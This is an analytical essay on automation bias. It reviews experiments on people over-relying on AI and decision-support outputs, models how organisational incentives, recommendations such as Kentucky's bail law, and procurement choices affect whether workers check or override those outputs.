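# Automation bias in organisations: how procurement, messaging and incentives shape trust in AI outputs

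## Automation bias as an error of individual judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself, and so to miss errors that the available evidence would have exposed. Psychologists first described it among pilots, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, finance, recruitment and public administration. It can arise wherever a person uses a decision support system, meaning software that supplies a score, prediction, draft or recommendation while the person formally decides.

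Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which pilots used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available besides the cockpit's alert message. When a false fire alert appeared, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that an alert message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The same source mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

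An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, such as shutting down an engine because of a false alert. An error of omission, which is less visible, is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour on a scan that the software left unmarked. Complacency means that the operator stops watching closely because the system seems to be working well. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate, and Romeo and Conti (2025) use the terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. The distinction is still useful because how closely people monitor a system is a different matter from whether they accept its output, which is where automation bias occurs.

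### Shortcuts, attention and learned trust

Human-factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, explain these errors through fairly ordinary features of the mind. Checking takes effort, and people try to save it. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago who did much of the early work, gave Aviation Today roughly this explanation. The article adds some social explanations. People slack off when they share a task, and they may treat the computer as a teammate who will cover for them. They also defer to authority, and may treat a computer as an authority if it seems cleverer than they are.

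*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links complacency to heavy workloads in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. But divided attention can't fully explain automation bias, which also occurs when people have only one task. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), argue that people are more likely to take an output on trust when it is harder to verify.

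That trust is mostly learned. When a system is right nineteen times out of twenty, its users learn that checking wastes time, so greater accuracy can make automation bias more likely. Romeo and Conti cite work by Duan and colleagues (2024) suggesting that people also carry trust from one AI system to the next, but rarely from one human colleague to another.

### The 1999 experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short "flights". They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when gauges strayed into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced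 these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss things or give faulty information, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. On six it gave no output, and on another six it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it gave no output (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, about 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one student followed none.

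The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Those who believed that the aid made their own responses more accurate tended to make more errors, as did those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. So people can doubt a system's reliability and still fail to check it in a particular case.

A follow-up experiment in the same NASA report tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member reduced neither omission nor commission errors. Nor did telling people that they must verify the aid's directives, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omissions. The participants were earning course credit and had no passengers to protect, so the results are limited evidence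 about real cockpits. Still, the lack of benefit from a second crew member is a bad sign for any workplace that relies on a second person to catch errors.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. The largest share were in healthcare. In one of these healthcare experiments, on mammography, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. Across all 35 experiments, Romeo and Conti found that trust and task complexity were the main drivers of automation bias, and that professional experience was the best protection against it.

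The review also includes three studies that found no automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed the algorithm more readily when its advice matched their ethnic stereotypes. Studies of police officers and of mental health diagnosis likewise found people accepting advice that agreed with what they already thought. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever fits an existing belief, could explain these results without any special trust in the machine. Romeo and Conti reply that it cannot explain why radiologists in another experiment relied on AI advice even though they rated it as lower in quality. That seems a fair reply for radiology, but it leaves open how much apparent automation bias in other fields is just people agreeing with advice that fits their beliefs.

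In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a smaller, more careful study, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a routine judgement that affects whether a genetic test will work. The experts did this once without AI and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing.

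In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts crossed that clinical threshold to side with it. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and abandoned a correct one in 38, an automation bias rate of about 7%. Average error still fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. There were 19 switches from a correct to an incorrect answer in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points under time pressure.

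The 7% and the mammography figures measure different things, so the 7% does not show that automation bias was milder. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The mammography figures measure how accurate readers remained when the AI was wrong.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to distrust some of the older results. Among the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker effects or none, and the survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. Expertise and incentive vary together in these studies, so the counts can't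 show which one reduced the bias. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were also experts on a familiar task, but they still showed automation bias.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment for governments by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. They cite only one source for this, so it is best read as a cautious summary. They also describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which supports the point about task and interface. In that experiment, described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people extracted greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports, and the researchers had planted errors in some of the suggested answers. Participants were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra effort, which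 depends on the design of the task, or when they already held a favourable view of AI, which is a trait of the person.

### When following the system is the right call

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can classify cases this way because they know the correct answers, but the worker has to choose before anyone knows whether the system is right.

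In the 1999 experiment, a student who did whatever the aid recommended and nothing else would have scored 88 out of 100. Students without the aid averaged 83.68, and students with it averaged 88.67, so the aided students' own judgement added less than one point to what blind obedience would have scored. A student who followed the aid and also checked every gauge could have scored 100, but checking takes effort.

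That price is what makes reliance reasonable or careless. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong and that a check would reveal it, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose checking an output takes one minute and repairing an undetected error takes ten. If checking would expose an error in 12 of every 100 outputs from one system, each check saves an average of 1.2 minutes of repair work and is worthwhile. If it would expose an error in only 2 of every 100 from a second system, each check saves an average of 0.2 minutes and isn't. Accepting outputs unchecked is therefore reasonable with the second system, though negligent with the first. It would be negligent with the second too if an undetected error meant a missed cancer rather than ten minutes of repair work.

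The pathology data show where the trouble lies when reliance goes wrong. Researchers often measure reliance by how far people move from their own first estimate towards the advice. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that runs from 0 to 1:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

An expert who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees the AI estimate 40% and settles on 30% has moved half-way towards the AI's estimate and scores 0.5. The pathologists averaged 0.51. Moving about half-way is sensible when the advice is honest and independent of one's own view, though people usually move only about 30% of the way towards a human adviser's estimate. By the half-way benchmark, the pathologists gave the AI's advice roughly the right weight on average. But they were poor at telling good advice from bad, as their reliance weakened but did not disappear when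 the AI's estimate was worse than their own.

Simply telling people to trust AI less would not fix automation bias and could reduce accuracy. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that their experience may also lead them to underuse correct advice.

### What the individual account leaves out

In practice, a worker controls very little in that inequality. Other people bought the system, which determines the error rate behind *p*, and set the caseload, which determines whether a one-minute check is trivial or means staying late. *L* is also split, because the patient or client bears the harm from an error, while the worker bears any penalty the employer imposes for the error, for being slow, or for disagreeing with the software.

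Experimenters mostly hold organisational factors fixed so that they can isolate a mental process. In the 1999 experiment, students could check a gauge with a glance, and no manager questioned them for ignoring the aid. Rosbach and colleagues used an on-screen countdown to put pathologists under time pressure, but they acknowledge that in clinics the pressure usually comes from the volume of cases. Romeo and Conti excluded qualitative studies from their review, which would be the most likely to describe a purchasing contract or a manager's instructions. Much also remains unexplained within the experiments themselves. In one with dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI.

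Psychology explains well why people fail to check an AI output, or check it and miss an error. But a theory of mental shortcuts does little to explain compliance, which is acting on an output that one privately believes to be wrong. This gap matters most when interpreting real cases. When an employee signs off on a wrong output, the file looks the same whether they never checked it, missed the error, or saw the error and decided that objecting was not worth the trouble.

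## What it costs a worker to question an AI output

A caseworker who doubts her software's recommendation has to spend time looking through the file. Recording a disagreement usually means filling in a form or having an awkward conversation with a supervisor. If she overrides the system and turns out to be wrong, colleagues may remember that she thought she knew better. The cost of questioning is everything a worker personally bears for checking, disputing or overriding an output: extra time, paperwork, lost standing, lost pay or exposure to blame. The definition is limited to personal consequences because harm to a claimant affects the caseworker's decision only as far as she cares about the claimant or expects somebody to hold her responsible.

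The argument that organisations help to produce automation bias rests on three premises:

1. Questioning an output costs the worker something.
2. The organisation sets much of that cost.
3. Workers take the cost into account, knowingly or not, when they decide whether to check and whether to override.

If all three are true, workers can defer to a system more often without thinking any better of it.

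The first premise is hard to deny, though questioning an output can take very little effort. In the 1999 flight experiment, checking meant glancing at a gauge. The second is true of caseloads, override forms and bonuses, but less true of some legal and professional risks. Courts and professional bodies decide part of what a doctor risks by departing from a recommendation, regardless of hospital policy. The third is a claim about behaviour and needs evidence. It also has to explain something that psychology alone does not, because the students in that experiment often followed wrong advice even though they had no boss to please.

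The conclusion is limited because more deference doesn't necessarily mean more error. If the software is better than the staff, an employer who discourages overrides may well improve decisions. Deference amounts to automation bias only when workers let through errors they could have caught with the evidence at hand.

### Three caseworkers, one signature

Suppose a housing office's software recommends refusing a claim because the applicant earns too much. The income figure is out of date, and a recent payslip in the file proves it. Three caseworkers handle files like this one, and all three sign the refusal.

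Three caseworkers each approve an AI-recommended refusal that a payslip in the file shows to be wrong. The first skims the file and misses the payslip, a kind of error psychologists have studied for decades. The second sees the payslip and knows the refusal is wrong, but complies by signing it because reversing it would take an afternoon and her manager dislikes reversals. The third no longer opens payslips. Months ago she found several similar errors and objected, but the refusals went out anyway, so she decided that looking was a waste of her time.

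The caseworker who complies shows no bias. She checked the AI output, trusted what she found over what it said, and then did as she was told. Treating her as biased would also suggest the wrong remedy, since a course on spotting outdated income figures would teach her something she already knows. If everyone who deferred at work were like her, "obedience" would be a better name for the problem.

But the objection doesn't cover the caseworker who has stopped checking. She doesn't privately think this refusal is wrong. She relied on the output instead of checking the file, and missed an error that a document in it would have exposed, so she fits the definition of automation bias. She stopped checking because of what happened to her earlier objections. Incentives can therefore change what people notice, as well as what they do about it.

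A stricter critic could reply that she isn't biased either, since she is responding sensibly to a job in which checking achieves nothing. That's fair if "bias" has to mean a fault in reasoning, but the definition of automation bias asks only whether the output replaced the check, not whether replacing it was sensible. I think the label matters less than knowing what would change her behaviour. It might change if a manager acted on her next objection, but probably not because of a lecture on mental shortcuts.

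The adherence rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the system's recommendation, does not distinguish between these three people. Experiments can have the same problem. In *Bias in the Loop*, people corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort. They may have noticed the errors and left them, or they may have checked less carefully because correcting anything would take more work.

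### When overriding is worth it

A small model makes the argument more precise. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the worker's own estimate of the chance that the output is wrong. Let *F* be the blame she expects for wrongly following it, and *W* the blame she expects for wrongly overriding it. Let *c* be the fixed cost of any override, right or wrong, such as filling in a form. (In the earlier inequality for checking, *c* was the cost of a check.)

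If she follows the output, she expects to lose *p* × *F*. If she overrides it, she loses *c* for certain, and also *W* if the output was right after all. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *F* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* + *W*) ÷ (*F* + *W*)

In an office where both kinds of mistake bring the caseworker 10 units of blame and overriding itself has no downside for her, the threshold is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. She therefore overrides whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals do equal harm, this is also the best rule for everyone else.

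In another office, "the system recommended it" is an accepted excuse, so *F* is only 4. *W* is still 10 and the override form adds 2, so the threshold becomes 12 ÷ 14, or about 86%. A caseworker who is 80% sure that the output is wrong will follow it here, though she would have overridden it in the earlier example.

The excuse alone would raise the threshold from 50% to about 71%, while the form alone would raise it only to 60%. So an employer could install a one-click override button and still have staff who almost never press it. If the form is a greater burden than the blame for following a wrong output, say 5 against 4, the threshold passes 100% and she will follow an output that she knows is wrong. Incentives can also lower the threshold. With *F* at 10, *W* at 4 and no form to fill in, it falls to about 29%, and she will reject some recommendations that she thinks are probably right.

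The same numbers determine how much checking she does. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time and a check always reveals it. Without checking, she follows every output and expects to lose 0.05 × *F* on each. With checking, she overrides the wrong ones and pays only *c* for each of those. The most a check may cost her before it stops being worthwhile is therefore

0.05 × (*F* − *c*)

That comes to 0.5 in the office that blames both mistakes equally and 0.1 in the office with the excuse and the form. If the time and trouble of opening a payslip come to 0.3, she will open it only in the first office. The software is equally accurate in both offices, and claimants lose just as much from its errors.

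Assuming that checks are perfect overstates their value to a worker, because a real check often leaves some doubt. Suppose she needs to be 86% sure that an output is wrong before she overrides it, but a check can make her at most 80% sure. She would follow the recommendation whatever she found, so the check is useless to her, however little effort it takes. Compliance can lead to inattention in this way, because someone who knows she won't act on an error has little reason to look for one.

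Caseworkers don't do this arithmetic; they only have to learn from experience which efforts achieve nothing. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which in effect add to *F*. *F* also depends on whether anyone discovers the wrongful refusal. If one in ten is discovered, a penalty of 40 gives an *F* of only 4.

### A recommendation can act as a default

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, and a recommendation is advice about what to do. If an algorithm predicts that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, somebody must decide that 30% is low enough before it can recommend release. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that many recommendations can be consistent with the same prediction, and that people tend to lump the two together as "the algorithm".

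McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), whose theory Albright treats as a companion to that study, built a model of what a recommendation does beyond conveying information. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as jailing a defendant or releasing him. Let *N* be the cost of needless caution and *B* the cost of a risk that goes badly. A person who minimises expected losses takes the risky action only if the chance of a bad outcome is below

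*N* ÷ (*N* + *B*)

McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra loss, Δ, which the decision-maker suffers if she takes the risky action against a recommendation to play safe and it goes badly. The threshold falls to

*N* ÷ (*N* + *B* + Δ)

Δ is the extra penalty a judge feels for a mistake made against the recommendation. If Δ and the penalties for wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing a defendant all equal 1, a recommendation to jail lowers her threshold for jailing him from a risk of one-half to one-third. A judge who puts the risk at 40%, after accounting for what the recommendation told her about the defendant, would release him if Δ were zero but jails him when Δ is 1. McLaughlin and Spiess call these recommendation-dependent preferences because the recommended action has become a default, and mistakes made against it hurt more than the same mistakes made in line with it.

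One institutional explanation is that bad outcomes attract scrutiny and formal audits, where a decision that went against advice looks worse. A hiring manager can more easily explain a disappointing recruit if every assessment was positive. The penalty for going against advice is also often larger for one kind of error than for another. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit.

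McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the same extra loss, Δ, from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more keenly than gains. If the recommended action is the reference point, Δ appears even without an auditor. This makes it harder to blame the employer, because a judge who fears an audit and a judge who hates losses caused by her own initiative would make the same choices. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, raise a similar concern that algorithmic advice can alter preferences, in a study of consumers choosing health insurance.

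In the model, when the extra loss Δ is larger, the decision-maker follows the recommendation at least as often, and her decisions are no better, and usually worse, for the employer. She often knows something that the machine doesn't, and the extra loss makes her disregard it. The distortion disappears when she is certain of the right answer, because she then expects no mistake, and it can be severe when a case is hard to call. In some settings, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none.

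One extension of McLaughlin and Spiess's model matches the override form more closely. In it, any departure from the recommendation is penalised, even if it turns out to be right, so a decision-maker may follow advice she knows is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess think this is less realistic for the cases they mainly have in mind, but it describes an organisation that deliberately penalises deviation.

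McLaughlin and Spiess propose adding a neutral output to "safe" and "risky", for cases where the system has low confidence that following its advice would beat the unassisted decision. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) similarly proposed training a sepsis-prediction algorithm to answer "I don't know". In a simple example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the machine's risk signal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If mistakes made by going against a safe recommendation carry no extra loss, the best design recommends the risky action in the lowest third of that range and the safe action in the highest third, and stays neutral in between. If those mistakes do carry an extra loss, both cut-offs move upwards, so the system recommends the safe action less often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a design with a neutral output can do at least as well as the human alone or the machine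 alone, whichever is better. Even withholding a risk score can help, although it removes information.

The proof for the three-way design assumes that the neutral output brings no extra loss and that people interpret it correctly. I worry that these assumptions may not hold in practice. Students in the 1999 experiment often missed problems when the aid was silent. An explicit "no recommendation" should be harder to misread than silence, but busy staff might still treat it as permission to move on. The design also works around the extra loss without removing it. An organisation that audits only the decisions that went against the software could also audit a sample of the others.

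Much of this also depends on the decision-maker and the designer agreeing about how bad each mistake is. If the two disagree, a recommendation may improve decisions by pulling them towards what the designer wants, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge. Kentucky's legislature wanted something like this.

### Kentucky's bail judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial or must first put up money. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

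Systems usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which changed people's decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. From March 2011, officers in its pretrial service scored each defendant with a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

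A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for every low-risk or moderate-risk defendant. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The recommendation was much more lenient than judges had been. It covered low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90% of the total, but only 32% of cases had been getting lenient bail. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, but it did so for scores below 14. Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade, and the legislature wanted fewer people in them.

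Albright compares two theories. In the first, recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction. Judges already had the risk levels, so the new law should have changed nothing. In the second, recommendations change the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Everyone can see the error if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a jailed defendant would have behaved perfectly. That gives judges a reason to be harsh, and a recommendation to release weakens it because the judge can say she followed the state's advice. In terms of the threshold model, the law lowered *F*, the blame for wrongly following.

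The data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright removed those offences from the sample.

The first design compares low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, before and after the law. Only the low-risk and moderate-risk cases received a recommendation, so anything else that affected all defendants alike should cancel out. The rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. It rose at every risk score from 0 to 13, by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60% for defendants who scored 0, and by 10.1 percentage points from a base of 18% for those who scored 13.

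The second design compares only defendants near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is barely different from one with 14, but after the law only the one with 13 came with a recommendation to release. Defendants just below the cut-off were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and the high-risk defendants were more likely to have a felony record. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 40% on a base of 16%.

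The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have been hearing it for the first time, a serious complication because part of the effect would then have come from new information. To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk labels, Albright compared defendants on either side of the border between low and moderate risk, who got the same recommendation but different labels. The low-risk label increased leniency by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who hadn't been using the labels would have reacted to them like everyone else, then judges had been using them in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

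In the remaining 20% of cases, the label may have been new information. At the cut-off between moderate and high risk, hearing the label could have changed the rate of lenient bail by at most 8.1 points, or 1.6 points across all cases. The recommendation itself therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for marginal cases. This range comes from point estimates and excludes their statistical uncertainty, which is considerable for the period before the law because that period lasted less than three months. Earlier accounts gave higher figures. McKay reported 50% for defendants just below the cut-off, and Albright (2024), a previous version of the study, reported 40%.

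I find a further, simpler check more persuasive. Albright looked at misdemeanour cases in which the defendant scored zero, meaning no pending charges, no convictions and no missed court dates. These made up 7% of the data. Any judge could tell within seconds that these defendants were low risk, so the score gave them no new information. Lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points in these cases, from a base of 66%.

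### What moved the judges

These results suggest that recommendations do more than inform people. They also weaken the common defence that a recommendation is only one of many things a person considers. Albright recalls that when researchers found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm, its developer replied that the recommendation was just one of many pieces of data doctors considered. Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other data, and the recommendation still changed their decisions.

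Blame may have been the reason, but this is less certain. Albright told McKay that after the law some of the blame for a lenient choice may fall on the legislature instead of the judge. But nobody measured how much blame judges expected, and the court records don't show what judges and officers discussed on the telephone. The direct support is anecdotal and comes from elsewhere. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and a district attorney then faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

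Other explanations would produce the same numbers. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from an elected legislature and they thought they ought to. Some may have disliked having to give a reason, even a two-word one, which discourages questioning but has little to do with liability. The recommended choice may also have become their reference point. A general change in attitudes to jail is less likely, since the use of lenient bail for high-risk defendants hardly changed. Albright's tests rule out much of the role of beliefs about a defendant's risk, but they can't separate these other motives.

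Other work cited in Albright's study gives the liability explanation some independent support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest was not evidence about the next person in court, but it may well have made judges more afraid of a lenient mistake. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement halved after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so that case can't isolate the effect of the recommendation.

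Kentucky also differs from an ordinary workplace. Its judges had no line manager or productivity target, and the checklist was much simpler than a modern AI system. They could override its recommendations with very little effort, and they often did. Even after the law, around half of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants faced money bail. An employee with a longer form to fill in and a supervisor who counts overrides would presumably depart from recommendations less often, although the Kentucky data can't show by how much.

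The study also doesn't show automation bias, because it measures how far judges moved towards the recommendation, not whether the extra releases were mistakes. An older study that Albright cites comes closer. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) looked at cases in which somebody had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines, and found that the errors pushed actual sentences up or down. Redoing the sum would have shown that those recommendations were wrong. But the judges may have overlooked the mistake, noticed it and complied, or stopped checking the arithmetic years before.

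## How buying decisions limit later questioning

Kentucky's judges could depart from a recommendation by giving a two-word reason. In most workplaces, how hard it is to disagree with software depends on choices made months before the first case arrived. Procurement, the process of specifying, selecting, contracting for and renewing a system, helps determine how long it takes to check an output, what the check could reveal and how many steps an override needs.

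Outside suppliers provide much of the AI that governments use. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) found that five of the seven US cities they studied had no capacity to build their own AI. They interviewed 19 city employees who oversee technology purchases, but not the staff who later work with the outputs. Most research on procurement has this limitation, so a contract's effect on workers' behaviour must often be inferred.

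### Buyers who will not use the software

In a full competitive purchase, a city publishes its requirements and vendors submit proposals. One procurement specialist shared a list of ten employees who had scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations. IT departments usually looked at security, ease of set-up and compatibility with the city's other software.

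Those criteria are sensible for a payroll program, which buyers can usually assume does what its programmers intended, but a prediction can be wrong even when the code works perfectly. The usual reviews didn't cover whether a system's predictions were valid, or whether it would work on cases unlike those used to build it. When one city bought a chatbot, it never discussed the risk of inaccurate answers with the vendor.

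Buyers tend to leave the design of human oversight to the vendor, according to Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*. Staff may then get an override function they can't use because the screen is badly designed or they have too little time. Abbasi and colleagues want buyers to specify which decisions need human confirmation, how staff can override or suspend recommendations, and where to send cases that look wrong. One of their example clauses lets staff override any recommendation and requires a log of both the recommendation and the final decision.

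A vendor could satisfy that clause with an override that takes a caseworker all afternoon to use. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend testing with representative users before the buyer accepts the system, which should expose the problem if the testers have to work at a normal pace. They have not tried out their proposal, so its effect on users is plausible but undocumented.

### A business case that spends the review time

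Suppose an office decides 600 cases a day and each takes ten minutes, for a total of 100 hours of work. A vendor offers software that drafts every decision, and the business case assumes that a person will need only two minutes to review each draft. That would cut the work to 20 hours a day. With eight-hour workdays, the office would need two and a half people instead of twelve and a half.

Staff used to spend much of the 80 hours saved reading files. Once the office has cut the posts, telling the remaining staff to review carefully won't give them that time back.

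Suppose a proper check still takes ten minutes, while glancing at a draft and signing it takes one. In 20 hours, staff can properly check 66 cases and must sign the other 534 at a glance. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, there are 30 errors a day, and checking 66 cases at random would find about three. Each missed error looks like carelessness when its file is reviewed alone, because somebody could have opened the payslip, but staff did not have time to do that for every case that day.

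The two-minute figure may be right. Software that gathers the relevant documents on one screen could make a proper check much faster, and the office could find out by timing staff on real files before signing the contract. If a proper check took five minutes, checking every case would take 50 hours, which is still half the original workload. Even if it took ten, an office that kept 40 staff hours a day instead of 20 could properly check 200 cases and glance at the other 400.

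These invented numbers show the most checking staff could do, but they don't predict how well staff would use the time. Experienced caseworkers might pick out the suspicious files and catch far more than three errors. The experimental evidence on time pressure is also mixed. In the tumour-cell study, the countdown made harmful switches to the AI's answer more serious but no more frequent.

### Does a more accurate tool reduce effort?

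A buyer who can't judge how staff will use a system will naturally pay for the most accurate one. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that this can backfire because people put less effort into supervising a tool that is usually right.

His model gives a correct decision a value of 1 and a full check a cost of *C*, somewhere between 0 and one-half. A check always reveals the right answer, so checking is worth 1 − *C*. Accepting the AI's output is worth *P*, the chance that the output is right. A person therefore checks only when

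*P* < 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.2, the dividing line is 80%. A person whose AI is right 75% of the time will check every case and never make a mistake. Give the same person an AI that is right 85% of the time and they will stop checking, so 15% of their decisions will be wrong. (In the full model, *P* varies from case to case, and a more precise AI produces more cases in which *P* is high enough to skip the check.)

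To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and gave each of them 44 job applications. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a measure of each person's mathematical ability. The recruiters had to decide which candidates were good enough at maths to interview, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised on twelve applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help. The main analysis covers the other 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

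| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | – | about 53% | about 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

The figures for the two AI groups come from adding Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the results without AI. Compared with recruiters without AI, those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, a clear difference. Those with the better AI were about a second and a half faster, but that gap could easily be due to chance. So the experiment shows that a tool with obvious flaws made people work harder, but not that a good tool made them work less than they would have alone. The extra time did not come with significantly more clicks to open sections of the application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

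The claim that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker still. The one-point gap in correct decisions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.52). Only a ten-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence showed a gap of even borderline significance (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some". Those words may have affected behaviour more than the accuracy figures did.

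Collins also points out, more importantly for a buyer, that the better AI would have scored 85% on its own, but recruiters using it scored about 74%. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a careful person always finds the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72.3% of the time, and more effort won't correct a decision if the people making it can't reliably spot the errors.

The experiment suggests that the accuracy of software on its own is a poor guide to the accuracy of staff using it, not that organisations should buy worse tools to keep staff alert. A buyer who wants to know how accurate staff will be with a tool has to test them together.

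### Accuracy on somebody else's cases

Vendors usually measure accuracy on their own data. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had no standard test sets for public-sector uses, so they couldn't easily compare vendors' figures. Some employees had learned to ask for performance statistics but didn't know what counted as a good result. One privacy manager said that nobody in her department had the expertise to say whether a figure was acceptable.

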